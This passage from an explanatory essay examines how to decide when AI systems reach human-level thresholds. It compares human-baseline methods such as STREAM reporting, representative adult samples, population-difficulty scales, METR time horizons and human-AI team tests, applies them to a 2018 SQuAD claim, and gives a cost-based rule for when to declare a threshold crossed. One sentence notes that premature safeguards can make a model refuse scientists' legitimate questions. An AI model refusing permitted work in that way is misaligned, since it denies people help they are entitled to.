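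Most recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but AI experts did too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's window by the same factor of one to three gives late 2028 to late 2035, although a correction based on short forecasts may not apply to longer ones.

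Whether faster progress shortens the disputed period depends on how the criteria differ. If they differ only in the strength of the human opponent, and the champion is rated 300 points above an ordinary grandmaster, a program that gains 30 points a year takes ten years to get from the grandmaster's level to the champion's. A program that gains 150 points a year takes two years, so the disputed period is one-fifth as long.

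Progress on one criterion may do little for another if they measure different abilities. Higher ratings did not protect Go programs from weak adversaries, for example. Most programs also became stronger by playing more games, which did not help them meet the separate requirement to learn from no more games than a human plays. Similarly, a model that writes excellent legal briefs may be no better at wiring a house.

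The last few tasks may also take much longer than the rest. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Their median forecasts gave even odds of AI being able to do 90 percent of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. The respondents therefore expected going from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as reaching 90 percent, but they answered before the recent rapid progress, so the real gap may be much shorter.

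## Rules for declaring a threshold crossed

A forecaster can give probabilities for several thresholds at once, but a company deciding whether to release a model has to say whether the model has crossed a particular one. Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding this, which differ mainly in which people they use as the human baseline and how much they leave to the tester's judgment.

### What a report has to disclose

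In 2025 Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed the human baselines that AI researchers use. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found small samples often made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty. Readers often can't check for these faults. *HumanVQA* (2026), which presents a test that asks questions about images, reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

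McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned such complaints into a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. So far it covers only tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A developer who compares a model with people has to state how many took part, their qualifications, how long they had and what they could look up. Full credit also requires the recruitment method, the uncertainty in the human score, and how the testers motivated the participants. All this applies even if someone else tested the people. The checklist also includes what results would have changed the developer's conclusion and whether the developer wrote this down beforehand, which makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the score.

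One of the checklist's sample answers describes a hypothetical baseline of 15 experts, each paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours. They average 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 51.7 to 72.3, so the test could not reliably distinguish them from a model that scored 55 or 70. Halving the interval's width would take about 60 experts and up to $96,000 in wages for a single test.

The checklist's main weakness is that it covers only reporting, so a developer could fully document a careless study and still get full marks. But disclosure can change how people read a result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including the one about results that would have changed the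 conclusion. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was uneven on one test, where the experts had to find every correct option and the model had to pick only one. That difference matters, since on the same test OpenAI's o3 tied with its predecessor o1 at 59 percent when each had to pick one option, but led by 44 percent to 35 when they had to find them all.

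### A representative sample of adults

A developer can meet every reporting rule and still choose a convenient group of people to compare its AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would fix the group in advance as a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school. These adults would take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.

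Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each ability, they would calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. The results form a profile rather than a single score, so excellent reasoning doesn't offset poor learning. They describe a system above the median on all ten as likely to perform well in many real-world contexts.

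Few people would score above the human median on all ten measures, as this standard requires. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would. A system could therefore fail this test and still do better than most people overall.

The sample also provides little information about experts. A thousand representative adults might include three or four doctors, and the 99th percentile would depend on the ten best people. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and that such tests can't replace testing a system where people will use it. They also note that researchers lack good tests for several of the ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition. Until those tests exist, no one can use the framework to reach a verdict.

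### One person in B to the power L

Romero and colleagues use the whole world's population as the reference group. They place each task on a scale for the ability it mainly requires. A task is at level L if about one person in B^L could do it, where B is a number called the base of the scale. If p is the share of people who would succeed, then

L = −log_B(p).

If 2 percent of people could solve a logic puzzle, its level in base 10 would be −log₁₀(0.02), or 1.7. A system that reliably solves puzzles at level 1.7 but fails at level 2.5 can solve puzzles that one person in 50 can solve, but not those that only about one in 300 can. That is much more informative than "human-level", and no one has to decide who counts as an expert.

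The scales came from earlier work that assumed a base of 10 for all 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. A language model had used written descriptions to give each question a level from 0 to 5. Romero and colleagues compared these levels with estimates of how many people would answer correctly and found very different bases, about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for volume, the amount of material a task involves. At level 3, one person in 133 would answer correctly for knowledge, but one in about 33,000 for volume. Calling a system "level 3" in both would be very misleading without this correction. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so people did about equally well at every level and the labels did not measure difficulty for them.

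Estimating p is difficult because nobody has tested a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues used results from existing tests, such as the PISA exams for 15-year-olds. They gave a language model the question, the correct answer, a description of the test-takers and the percentage who got it right. They asked it to predict the percentage for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. They did this with five models and 27 wordings of the request.

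To check the method, they gave the models the score of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and had them predict the score of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the models made the estimates worse. Their predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true scores, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted score.

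Even the smaller errors are serious for hard tasks. If 1 percent of people can do something and the model estimates 4 percent, the task drops from level 2 to level 1.4. The check was also easier than the real job, because its subgroup belonged to the group the models had to predict, while the real job relies on schoolchildren in a few dozen countries, who are a poor guide to adults everywhere. The levels probably separate common abilities from uncommon ones well enough, but for tasks that fewer than one person in 100 could do, they depend almost entirely on the language model's estimates.

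### How long a task takes people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under two hours to over 20 hours.

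METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR finds them mainly through its staff's professional networks and requires them to pass a qualifying task, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Because they are new to each project, METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who does such work every day. One of the method's main developers also writes in a 2026 METR note that top engineers would be faster.

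If top engineers needed half as long for every task, all the task lengths would halve, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to about 2 hours 25 minutes without any change in the model. Horizons have been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so timing the faster engineers would delay the crossing of a 167-hour threshold, about a month of work, by only about four months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, an error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months in either direction. On SQuAD, the choice of readers moved the date by nearly five years, because scores near the top of a test rise slowly.

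METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, leaving out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in two and four hours and a third quits after eight, the task's length is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours. Counting the failure as eight hours would make it the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, objects that people could drop tasks they were stuck on and mostly had to stop after eight hours. METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. That is reasonable, but it means a task that most people failed can be given a short length.

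None of these choices changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent in ErnestScribbler's analysis, so METR's trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. Even the trend can be misleading, because a task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

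The method takes more human labor as models improve. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November update added much longer tasks, but the human completion times for them are estimates. Any verdict that a model had crossed a threshold of a month's work would therefore rest partly on estimates. The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

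### People working with AI

All these rules compare a system with people working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is usually the wrong target. Developers build what benchmarks reward, so tests that pit AI against people encourage them to build systems that replace workers and to neglect skills such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much better people do with AI.

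Research by Bansal and colleagues shows that the most accurate AI system isn't always the best partner for a person. Suppose one system makes ten errors in 100 cases, and a person can spot and correct eight of them because they follow a pattern. Another system makes eight errors, but they are unpredictable and the person spots only one. The second system is more accurate alone, at 92 percent compared with 90, but the person gets 98 cases right working with the first system and 93 working with the second.

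METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small test in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody worked without AI, the result shows how much more useful the newer model was but can't establish whether either model had reached a human level.

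Because tests with people are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for early versions and real people before release. They concede that simulated people probably lack the fatigue, biases and variety of real users. They also acknowledge that results depend on how good the participants are at working with AI. A team result therefore depends on who takes part even more than an ordinary comparison does, because people differ in their skill with the tool as well as at the task.

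Team tests still need a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed study of fixing problems in software includes people working alone and AI working alone, because otherwise nobody could tell what the combination adds. They also want to keep standalone tests, and mention self-driving cars as a case that needs them. What to test depends on the decision. Team tests suit decisions about whether doctors should supervise a diagnostic system or whether a model could help a novice do something dangerous, while a company deciding whether to use machine translation without anyone checking it needs a test of the system alone.

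### SQuAD in January 2018

The table applies each rule to Alibaba's claim that its system had outdone a real person on the reading test SQuAD.

| Rule | What it would have added | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM's disclosures | The workers' low pay, their pace and the uncertainty in their score | Much weaker |
| Representative adults | New human scores, graded in the same way as the system's | Fairer, but still open to challenge by practised readers |
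| Population levels | An estimate of how many people worldwide could answer each question | Less dramatic, but distorted by who reads English |
| Task length | The questions took a hurried worker 24 seconds | True and unremarkable |
| People with AI | How well readers did when using the system | A different claim |

The dataset's creators had already published how they paid the workers and computed the human score in their 2016 paper, but the announcement left these details out. STREAM's requirement that developers repeat such details in their own reports would have helped more than another study.

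Even so, the most useful rule would have been to state in advance what would count against the claim. The systems beat the human score on exact match but trailed it by more than 2.5 points on F1, which gives partial credit. If Alibaba had committed to beating the human score on both metrics, it could not have made the claim in January, and no system would have qualified until September 2018. The systems would also have failed an equivalence test with a two-point margin on each metric. If the announcement had named crowd workers as the reference group, the higher scores of practised readers would have set a separate threshold, which systems passed later, instead of contradicting the claim.

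### Declaring too early or too late

A wrong verdict on SQuAD mostly led to inaccurate headlines, but the consequences can be much more serious when someone has to act on the verdict. If a developer concludes too late that a model has expert-level knowledge of biology, it may release the model without necessary safeguards. If it concludes this too early, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards, and the model may refuse legitimate questions from scientists. For an employer who replaces translators, the risks are reversed, since declaring parity too early puts errors into contracts and declaring it too late means paying for work a machine could have done.

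How sure someone needs to be depends on these costs. If C_early is the cost of declaring too early and C_late the cost of declaring too late, it pays to declare once the probability that the system has crossed the threshold exceeds

C_early / (C_early + C_late).

If declaring a threshold crossed too late would do nine times as much harm as declaring it too early, as might be true for a dangerous model, the developer should act once the probability that it has been crossed reaches 10 percent. For an employer deciding on contracts, an early declaration might be nine times as harmful as a late one, in which case the employer should wait for 90 percent. At a probability of 50 percent, only the developer should treat the threshold as crossed.

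A human baseline that is too low also makes the developer too cautious and the employer not cautious enough. If a study's sample is too small to show whether a model is better or worse than experts, the developer can't use it to rule out danger, and the employer can't use it to justify replacing anyone. In Reed and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of experts or plausibly level with them on all six tests, so for a safety decision, none of the tests ruled out expert-level ability.

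Developers also have to allow for the time they need to respond. Suppose safeguards take six months to put in place, the threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours, and horizons double every four months. The horizon will grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in those six months, so the work has to start when it reaches 59 hours. If the people METR timed were faster than the relevant experts by the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis, a measured horizon of 59 hours would be about 136 hours for those experts, and the safeguards would be ready about five months late.
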